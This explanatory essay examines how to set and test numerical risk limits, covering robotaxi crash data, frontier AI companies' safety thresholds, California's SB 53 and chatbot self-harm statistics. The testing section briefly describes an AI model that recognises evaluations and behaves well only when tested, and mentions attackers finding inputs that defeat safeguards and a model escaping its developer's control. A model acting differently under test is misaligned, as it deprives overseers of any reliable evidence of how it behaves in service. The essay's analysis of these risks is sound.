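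By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost as far as Kalra and Paddock's test requires. The company compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
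| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Luck could have affected such a small count. Using the version of the rule for three failures, the 95 per cent upper limit on Waymo's rate is about 0.03 per million miles, a seventh of the human rate.

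These figures do not show whether Waymo passes Kalra and Paddock's test, which requires a record with no deaths. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant comparison. Its mileage total also combines many versions of its software, whereas the rule of three assumes that the system stays the same. A company that never restarts the count may be relying on miles driven by software it no longer uses, but restarting at every update would prevent it from ever finishing the test.

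Independent researchers have reached similar results over a shorter distance. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), used crash reports from 2021 to 2024. They had to judge which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, and kept only 22 per cent of 736. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. The results varied by city, from 76 per cent fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

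Waymo's competitors cannot be checked this way because they must report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) makes the same point about earlier studies of crash rates. A rate for the whole industry therefore requires an estimate of the distance driven. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) puts the American total at about 300 million miles by the end of 2025. It estimates that reported incidents fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles between 2024 and 2025, while annual mileage more than tripled. On those figures, the number of reported incidents nearly doubled.

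A message to the same mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that Kalra and Paddock ignored everything about a car except its mileage. Nobody would develop such a car without extensive precautions, so the useful question is how far test driving raises the confidence that engineers already have. Suppose engineers are 90 per cent sure that a shutdown system almost never fails, and think that otherwise it fails on 1 demand in 1,000. After 3,000 trials without a failure, they can be more than 99 per cent sure that it almost never fails. If they had started at 50 per cent, the same trials would have brought them to about 95 per cent. This reasoning is more realistic, but the result depends partly on the engineers' initial judgement, which a regulator would also have to examine.

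### As safe as which driver?

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to issue safety principles designed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that their use improves road safety overall. The Act became law in May 2024, but the authorisation scheme depends on these principles and on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would implement the Act in full in the second half of 2027 and allow pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026.

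A careful and competent driver is a stricter standard than the average driver, who is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Suppose such lapses account for 10 per cent of the miles and 40 per cent of the crashes. The remaining driving then accounts for 60 per cent of the crashes over 90 per cent of the miles, so its crash rate is a third below the average. Nobody knows the real proportions. Waymo has a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because there are no records of how many miles they drive. This uncertainty hardly matters for a fleet with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes, but it could determine whether a vehicle only slightly better than average meets the standard.

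Using human drivers as the comparator has the advantage of providing a number without anyone having to put a price on a life, and it uses a risk the public already knows. But people tolerate a lot of danger on the roads. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a car that covers 10,000 miles a year has about a 1 in 9,200 chance per year of being in a crash that kills somebody. The possible victims include pedestrians and people in other cars, so no single person bears the whole risk. Even so, the figure is close to HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public and about a hundred times the Dutch limit for living near a factory. This criterion also doesn't require a manufacturer that matches human drivers to improve further, whereas ALARP would.

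An average can also hide a particular danger. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless cars on freeways an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred the company from driving or testing them there. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered a closed construction zone on a freeway, and another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. A similar restriction in May had led to corrections, but they did not stop the problem.

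The regulator's decision is compatible with Waymo's statistics, which compare crashes on surface streets and exclude freeways. It's also reasonable, because workers behind a barrier gain little from a low average crash rate if the cars repeatedly make a mistake there that human drivers seldom make. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, thinks human drivers are a sensible starting point but that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" if they are to expand. Comparing robotaxis with human drivers does not determine how much safer a regulator should require them to be, or which individual failures it should forbid regardless of the average.

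### Why the rule fails for general-purpose models

A chatbot usually produces enough answers to test a strict limit. Claiming that at most one answer in a million does serious harm requires 3 million harmless answers, and a service that handles a billion requests a day produces that many answers in about four minutes. But checkers still have to recognise the harmful ones. If they notice only half, the limit that n answers can support doubles from 3 ÷ n to 6 ÷ n. They may never learn of advice that causes an injury weeks later.

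The rule also assumes that the trials resemble the conditions of use. That is roughly true for a taxi that stays on the same streets, but people keep finding new uses for a general-purpose model. Suppose a model has passed 30,000 tests, which supports a limit of 1 in 10,000. If 5 per cent of its work then shifts to an unfamiliar task on which it fails once in 100 attempts, that task alone produces an overall failure rate of 1 in 2,000. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a frontier system's capabilities depend on the prompt, the tools connected to it and the other systems around it, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse it. Testers cannot draw a representative sample of uses without a list of them.

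Some users look for failures on purpose. If one input in a million defeats a model's safeguards, random testing will probably miss it, and ordinary users will rarely type it. But an attacker who finds it can use it every time and share it with others. For that attacker, the failure probability is close to 1, however many ordinary requests the model has handled safely. The relevant measure is therefore the effort needed to find such an input, which the rule of three does not estimate.

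Every copy of a model has the same faults. A million copies running for an hour provide a million hours of experience, but only with today's conditions. If something new later triggers a shared fault, many copies can fail together, a risk that the average failure rate doesn't measure. Using models from different companies would help only if their faults differed, and Butler and Finelli's objection to assuming independence applies to those models too.

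The last assumption is that a system behaves the same way under test as in service. A relay cannot detect that it is being tested, but an AI model may pick up cues that distinguish an evaluation from ordinary use and respond differently. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where experts raised this concern. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, more tests of the same kind add no evidence about how it will behave in service. Testers would need trials that the model cannot distinguish from real use, or a way to inspect how it arrives at its answers.

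### Estimating risk from scenarios

For AI harms that nobody can count in advance, some researchers estimate the risk by breaking a possible disaster into steps. Nuclear engineers have used this approach since the 1970s and have failure data for many of the steps. AI researchers mostly lack such data, so they ask experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early estimates must rely heavily on expert judgement because many AI risks have no precedent, and notes that the American nuclear regulator also uses expert judgement.

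The most detailed attempt so far concerns criminals and spies who use AI to attack computer systems. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They followed the six steps of a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025): choose the scenarios, break each into factors, estimate the risk without AI, choose indicators of AI ability, estimate how that ability changes each factor, and combine the estimates. Each model has the form:

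expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 gangs each make 10 attempts a year, 5 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs $200,000. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by half, the loss rises to about $51 million, because the increases multiply. Errors in the estimates also multiply, so if experts disagree threefold about each of three factors, their totals can differ 27-fold.

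For their indicators, Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, that measure hacking skill. They asked experts to imagine an AI system that could complete a given task and to estimate how much it would help an attacker. Of the 43 experts they approached, nine took part, and they assessed only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed and revised their answers. Because one scenario required 50 such sets of estimates from each person, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts for the other scenarios. One human expert checked the model's answers for implausible values.

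In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of October 2025 increased the expected loss. It appeared to reduce the loss in the other two, partly because the simulated experts thought that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The researchers suspect that part of this reduction came from how the language model handled uncertainty.

The comparison between human and simulated experts shows how wide the uncertainty is. Their probability estimates differed by 6 per cent on average and never by more than 15 per cent, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. In the ransomware scenario, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human experts also disagreed with one another most about quantities, and more so as the imagined AI became more capable. One of them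 gave a figure that was a third of the baseline the researchers had supplied, apparently without noticing. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers to help experts find exactly where they disagree, which is difficult when everybody describes a risk as "high".

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) starts from the threshold instead of the attack. It proposes a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable has a probability that depends on the variables feeding into it. Murray and colleagues also use such networks to combine the steps of an attack, but this one includes the state of the defences and is meant to estimate the probability that a threat crosses a chosen threshold. As an invented example, suppose AI-written phishing emails fool 10 per cent of employees at firms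 with old filters and 2 per cent at firms with new ones. If 30 per cent of firms have new filters, the overall rate is 7.6 per cent. If a survey then puts that share at 60 per cent, the analyst changes one input and the rate falls to 5.2 per cent.

This makes it easy to update an estimate and to see what it depends on, but it requires many inputs. A variable that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations, and nobody has data for most of them. Standard networks also cannot represent loops, such as defenders improving their filters in response to attacks and attackers adapting in turn.

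At the workshop, 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance discussed both methods but did not agree on a best method. One concern was that most models treat the inputs as independent, though an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. If an attack has four steps and each succeeds half the time, the attack succeeds about 6 per cent of the time when the steps are independent and 50 per cent when they always succeed or fail together. Murray and colleagues partly address this problem by asking for the probability of each step given that the previous one succeeded.

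A more basic concern is that nobody can check the results. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Researchers can test parts of a model, for example by measuring how much an AI system helps novice hackers, and can vary the inputs to see whether the result changes much. Workshop participants favoured building several models and comparing them, since two models may give different estimates of the total loss but still point to the same safeguard as the one that would reduce it most. Using AI systems as experts adds a further problem of circularity, because the estimate comes from the same kind of system as the one being assessed.

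The participants also warned that many current estimates may be lower bounds, since each model covers only the scenarios that its builders thought of. An underestimate can still help a company decide which safeguard to install first, but a regulator deciding whether a system is safe enough needs to know how high the risk could be.

### What a limit can do when nobody can confirm it

A limit that no test can confirm may still influence the design. Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit is so strict that engineers cannot let the loss of an aircraft depend on any single part. They have to add backups and keep them separate, and they can check that they have done both. The limit has this effect only because engineers can calculate how the failure probabilities of separate parts combine. Such a limit gives much less guidance for a trained model without a comparable theory, though it can still lead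 a developer to put an independent safeguard around the model.

It is also much easier to show that a system breaks a limit than that it complies. If a system fails no more than once in a billion hours, the chance of seeing a failure in its first million hours is at most 1 in 1,000, so a failure that early is strong evidence that the system fails more often than that. A regulator can therefore let a developer deploy a system in stages, require it to report failures, and keep the power to stop the deployment. This approach suits failures that are visible and small at first, such as a car entering a construction zone, but it's a poor plan where the first failure could be a catastrophe.

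The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of a discussion at the AI Action Summit, records the objection that frontier AI is too new and too general for limits like those in aviation. Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it. The reply is partly right, because a limit can prompt the research needed to tell whether a system meets it. But until someone does that research, a precise number can make a weak estimate look scientific.

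For such a limit to constrain anyone, whoever sets it must also decide whether a developer can meet it with a best estimate of the risk or must show that even the high end of the plausible range is below it. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 per year, and a developer's best estimate is 1 in 50,000 but could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. The risk then lies between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 500,000, so the system passes on the best estimate but fails on the high end. With uncertainty as wide as in the ransomware study, this choice can matter more than whether the limit is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000. If the rule doesn't specify which estimate counts, the developer will make the choice by deciding which one to report.

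## Writing thresholds for frontier AI: what companies and laws do now

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers of frontier AI promised to publish thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them. Others joined later. The wording resembles HSE's top region, where a risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits. But each company could define its thresholds by model capabilities, risk estimates, existing safeguards or other factors, and most chose capabilities.

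### What the companies wrote

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared how three leading developers word their thresholds. They quoted earlier versions of Anthropic's policy, so the table below uses Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December. The other two columns use the versions they quoted, from April and September 2025.

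| Threshold for | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | AI can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | AI gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | AI helps actors with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
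| Cyberattacks | None | AI "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | AI helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| AI research | AI could replace all the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or it doubles the pace of AI progress | AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months | AI "substantially" accelerates progress |

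Anthropic and OpenAI also have higher thresholds for more dangerous weapons, and OpenAI has one for more dangerous cyberattacks. None of the thresholds in the table includes a probability. Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a risk threshold because it mentions expected harm, but it gives no figure for it.

Differences between companies' thresholds affect when safeguards are required. In one test, an AI system has to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and OpenAI treated it as having crossed the cyber threshold and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10. Anthropic had no cyber threshold, but it restricted the model to selected organisations even though none of its other thresholds required this.

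Words such as "significantly" also cover a wide range of risks. Once a model crosses the weapons threshold in the table, Anthropic recommends that its developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. If a model doubles the yearly chance of an attack, the attack could be called "significantly more likely" whether the chance started at 1 in a million or 1 in 100, but the model adds 10,000 times as much risk in the second case.

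A company can also reword a threshold written in words when its models reach it. Anterola and colleagues report that in April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that "many models already" met its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons if read literally. The company said this reading did not match the risk it had in mind. The July version applies to AI that can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The new wording may well describe the danger better, but neither version is based on a stated level of risk, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic corrected the threshold or relaxed it.

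Companies have been more cautious about uncertain test results. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met its threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but treated the model as if it did. Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4. This resembles HSE's convention of assuming that an event will happen when its likelihood is highly uncertain.

### Absolute and marginal risk

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic's original policy committed it to keeping catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers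 would set the pace.

The argument has some force, but it leads developers to judge a model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to that from everyone else's models. This has the same weakness as the Dutch limit that an owner could meet by splitting a site in two. If ten developers each add a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per year, the total is about 1 in 100, but each developer can truthfully say that the others cause nine-tenths of the danger.

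Anthropic's policy provides some protection against this. It requires the company to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the assessment. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

Anthropic publishes these assessments every three to six months. The headings of its August *Risk Report* (2026) describe the expected harm from known misalignment (AI systems acting on goals their developers did not intend) as "low". They describe severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally as "very unlikely". One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 20 and another 1 in 10,000.

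### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed deriving capability thresholds from a tolerable level of risk. Someone first sets a risk threshold, and analysts then build a risk model that traces how an AI system's capabilities could lead to harm. They use it to find the capabilities at which the risk would exceed the threshold, and the safeguards that would bring it back down. The company tests its systems for those capabilities, so it does not need a new risk estimate for every release.

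Suppose a regulator decides that an AI model may add at most 1 in 10,000 per year to the chance of a biological attack that kills more than 50 people. Analysts estimate that five groups a year would try to carry out such an attack with the model's help. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most:

1/10,000 ÷ 5 = 1 in 50,000

The capability threshold is the lowest test score at which experts expect the model to give that much help. If safeguards stop nine in ten groups from getting the help, the permitted increase rises to 1 in 5,000, and the company can release a more capable model. If there are 50 groups instead of five, the limits become ten times stricter.

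Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in this. A company that chooses its tolerable risk in advance cannot so easily decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. A common unit, such as expected deaths, also lets it apply the same strictness to cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas capability thresholds chosen separately may allow far more risk in one field than in another. Companies that consider whether a capability could cause a disaster, but not how likely that is, may also set some thresholds too strictly.

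Their main objection is that estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable. A risk threshold also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and setting one requires difficult judgements about benefits, the cost of safeguards and uncertainty. They therefore recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them, and that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now.

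This is a sensible compromise. The company makes its estimates earlier, when it has less at stake and outsiders have time to check the reasoning, though the estimates themselves are no better. But if the company publishes only the resulting threshold, nobody else can tell how much risk it allows, as with a risk graph under IEC 61508.

### Grading the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, checked whether the twelve companies that had published a safety framework stated a risk tolerance in it. They work at SaferAI, which had helped one of the twelve, G42, write its framework. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored the criteria on how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, another scored those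 on how companies organise their decisions, and two more checked the results for consistency.

Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 per cent.

The companies scored particularly low on setting a risk tolerance. Meta got 22 per cent, OpenAI 16 per cent and xAI 13 per cent, and the rest scored below 10 per cent. Some companies described the harms they wanted to prevent. Meta listed catastrophic outcomes such as widespread economic damage from fraud. xAI specified more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, and OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. None of the twelve companies combined a severity with a probability or documented a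 process for choosing its tolerance. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round them.

Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that companies had weakened without a clear explanation. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, which its Grok 4 model exceeded in tests of hacking skill. xAI left those thresholds out of the final version, released in August 2025.

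The grades apply to documents, so a company may score badly because it publishes little, even if it is careful, or score well while breaking its promises. The researchers checked whether a framework contained a commitment, not whether the commitment was a good one. They graded a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced. Their choice of criteria and weights affects the overall percentages, but not the finding that none of the twelve frameworks includes a tolerable probability.

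### Putting numbers on the thresholds

Anterola and colleagues tried to supply some of the missing numbers so that outsiders could compare companies' thresholds. They follow Murray and colleagues' six steps and estimate harm in much the same way. For each kind of attack, they multiply attempts per year by the probability of success and the harm per success to get the expected yearly harm. They do this with and without AI, add up the differences across all kinds of attack, and multiply the total by a factor for how freely people can use the model. The factor is 1 for a service open to the public, lower if the company vets its customers, and possibly higher if anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards.

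They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that a publicly available model with the abilities of Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year. But they chose the inputs themselves, including how many extra attacks AI would cause and how well each kind of restriction works. They also divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack so that the parts added up to the total.

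About 73 per cent of the extra harm comes from phishing and other low-skill crimes, and the calculation ignores the help AI gives defenders. If defenders cancelled three-quarters of the extra harm from these crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. If the cost without AI were only $100 billion, the original figure would fall to about $13.6 billion.

Anterola and colleagues compare their figure with the $1 billion threshold in American state laws. To get below it, a company would have to reduce people's effective access to the model to about 1.5 per cent of what a public service allows. The researchers acknowledge a mismatch, since the laws refer to damage from a single incident, while their figure is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. A more basic problem is that nobody has decided that $1 billion a year of additional cybercrime is tolerable.

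Perhaps for this reason, the minimum standard they propose does not depend on the money. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete the 32-step attack within a fixed computing budget. This is a capability threshold, though a much more precise one than the companies' own.

The proposal's statistics need more work. To prevent one lucky run from deciding the result, the proposal would apply the rule only if the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero. But with the type of interval it specifies, a single success is enough to put the lower end above zero. Ten runs are also too few to clear a model, because one that fails all ten could still have a success rate of up to 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

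For biological weapons, they concluded that there was too little evidence to support any number. Researchers can check estimates of cybercrime against records of breaches and losses, but sophisticated biological attacks have been too rare to provide observed rates of attempts or success. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to avoiding detection. AI has helped most with the early stages, which depend on information, and less with obtaining, preparing and releasing the agent.

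How much AI helps an attacker depends on which stage of the attack it assists. Suppose half of all attackers produce a workable plan and 1 in 1,000 of those succeed in the remaining stages, so the overall chance of success is 1 in 2,000. Perfect advice on planning could at most double that to 1 in 1,000, while AI that made success in the later stages ten times as likely would raise it to 1 in 200.

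No test that other researchers can repeat covers the whole process. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest. Participants who used Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on written laboratory protocols as those without it, and the figure for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic judged the next model slightly less helpful. The samples were small, so these differences may be due to chance. Declining to give a number was right, and their account of the missing evidence is more useful than a guess would have been.

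They took a third approach to AI that speeds up AI research, where the possible harms are too varied to model. They looked for a threshold compatible with all three companies' wording and proposed progress at five times the usual pace for at least three months. Three months at that pace would produce 15 months' worth of progress, 12 more than usual. Anthropic's threshold of two years' progress in one year also amounts to 12 extra months. Such a threshold is measurable in principle, but it does not measure how dangerous the faster progress would be.

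### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Koessler and colleagues consider this threshold a reasonable first filter, because training computation is easy to measure, but a poor basis for deciding whether a model is safe enough.

A developer of such a model can show that it complies with the Act by signing the EU's Code of Practice and giving the EU's AI Office a safety framework. The code's chapter on safety and security (2025) sets no tolerable probability and instead requires signatories to set their own criteria for accepting a risk. They must define measurable tiers of risk based on a model's capabilities and justify how they use these tiers to decide that a risk is acceptable. They may also add estimates of risk to the tiers. The code turns the companies' practice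 of using capability thresholds into a requirement and adds a duty to explain them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same casualty and damage thresholds.

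Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that the legal definition of a violation is unclear. Anterola and colleagues point out that the law does not penalise a developer for failing to meet an industry-wide standard. A company therefore takes a greater legal risk by making precise promises than by making vague ones, which is a poor incentive if regulators want measurable thresholds.

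SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk" has not replaced the companies' own. In its policy, Anthropic uses the term for the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and it addresses the legal definition in separate documents. An attack that killed 60 people would meet the legal definition but be far smaller than the disasters Anthropic's policy is mainly meant to prevent.

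### A draft federal law

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that under the bill, independent evaluators, whom the developer could pay, would assess the company and its models. They would have to report any catastrophic risk they found to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge to block the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

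The bill uses California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. According to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026), officials would also have to show that the threat was "imminent" and that nothing else could prevent the catastrophe. States could no longer enforce stricter safety laws.

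Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called this an "absurdly high bar" and argued that people would be safer if Congress did nothing. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged that the draft was much weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act and arguably made it even harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the thresholds came directly from California law. He said the bill would not free companies from liability or prevent the government from using its other powers, but he accepted that it might be time to reconsider the thresholds. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will revise the draft. In November its chief executive, Amodei (2026), outlined five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace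 the Frontier, Part 2*, including compulsory risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed of AI development.

Cimino gets the figures right but overlooks how the draft bill would use them. In California's law, the definition determines which risks a developer must plan for, so a lower figure would only require more planning. In the draft bill, the same definition determines when the government may intervene, and a danger to 40 people would not be enough. Cimino also doesn't explain the bill's requirement that a threat be imminent, which is not part of the definition.

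### A size of harm without a frequency

The American figure of more than 50 people is close to the 50 deaths in HSE's criterion for major accidents, although the American laws also count serious injuries. Unlike the AI rules, HSE's criterion also sets a maximum frequency for such accidents.

| Rule | Size of harm | Limit on its probability |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's criterion for major accidents | 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 per year |
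| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | No figure; SB 53 refers to a "foreseeable and material" risk |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Same as SB 53 | No figure; the threat must also be "imminent" |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None |
| Anthropic's policy (July 2026) | Threats to humanity's existence or to global systems | No figure; a "strong argument" that harm is not "significantly more likely" |

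People can foresee very unlikely events, so the word "foreseeable" sets no minimum probability. Once an analyst has described how a model could help somebody poison a city's water, the danger is foreseeable whether its probability is 1 in 10 or 1 in a billion. "Material" presumably excludes trivial risks, but it doesn't specify a probability either. If one company takes it to mean at least 1 in 100 per year and another at least 1 in 100,000, the second company will plan for risks a thousand times less likely than the first company will.

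"Imminent" is mainly about time. A plant at HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 per year has about a 1 in 1.8 million chance of a major accident on a given day. HSE would regard a plant a hundred times more dangerous as intolerable, but nobody would call an accident there imminent, because the daily chance would still be only about 1 in 18,000. The test suits emergencies, such as a model that has escaped and is attacking a power grid. It is much less suited to decisions about releasing a model, because the government's best chance to prevent harm may come months before the harm would occur. Once a developer lets people download the model, it can't recall the copies.

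There is a reasonable case for setting thresholds in words instead of numbers. Courts have long experience of deciding what somebody should have foreseen, and the phrase "reasonably practicable" worked in British law for decades before HSE put numbers beside it. If a legislature wrote a limit of 1 in 5,000 into an AI law today, no developer could show that it complied. But British courts and inspectors could draw on long experience of mines and factories to interpret their phrase. Under SB 53, a developer makes the first judgement about which of its model's risks are "material", and it has no comparable record to guide it.

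## Setting limits on harm spread thinly over many people

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and gives each of them a one in a million chance per year of dying because of it. That adds up to 1,000 deaths a year, although HSE treats an individual risk of that size as broadly acceptable. A limit on individual risk would not stop the service, since the British limit for the public is a hundred times higher. The harm would also barely show on an FN curve, because the deaths happen one at a time. HSE's criterion for major accidents starts at 50 deaths, and the old Dutch line starts at ten.

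TU Delft comments that society may no longer accept a slightly faulty car once 10 million are on the road and together cause 100 deaths a year, even though the risk to each individual hasn't changed.

Diffuse harm reaches many people in small or hard-to-trace amounts, with no single accident to count. AI can cause it through rare but severe injuries, errors that mostly affect one group, and slow changes in how people live and work. A failure probability suits some of these harms much better than others.

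### Rare, severe injury: chatbots and self-harm

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this comes to about 1.2 million people. The estimate doesn't measure how many of them the chatbot harmed or helped.

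Danish researchers searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "ChatGPT" and found 38 patients whose illness a chatbot seemed to have made worse, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. PsyPost reports that delusions had worsened in 11 of these cases and that six involved suicidal thoughts or questions about methods of self-injury. The researchers also found 32 cases in which using a chatbot for therapy or companionship seemed constructive, according to Futurism.

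The 38 cases amount to about 1 patient in 1,400, but this is not a failure probability, because staff will have missed some cases or left them out of their notes, and many of the 54,000 patients may never have used a chatbot. The researchers say that their study does not prove causation. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, likewise concludes that the evidence so far cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Some families are asking courts to decide the question. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death, and the legal group Tech Justice Law announced three more suits against OpenAI in October 2026.

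The failure probability, meaning the chance per user per year that the chatbot causes a death or serious injury, is extremely hard to measure. About 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. If the billion users are typical, about 90,000 of them will die this way each year anyway, and 1,000 additional deaths would raise the total by about 1 per cent. Even in a randomised trial, researchers would need to follow roughly 700 million people in each group for a year before the expected difference was twice the normal chance variation. If investigators could reliably tell which deaths the chatbot had caused, then by the rule of three, 3 million users followed for a year without such a death would be enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below one in a million.

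Companies therefore measure the chatbot's answers instead. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI scored its updated GPT-5 model as 91 per cent compliant with the behaviour it wanted, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the remaining 9 per cent is not the failure rate in ordinary use. The clinicians it consulted agreed on which answers were desirable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Such a test can show that one model is better than another, but it can't support a limit of one in a million.

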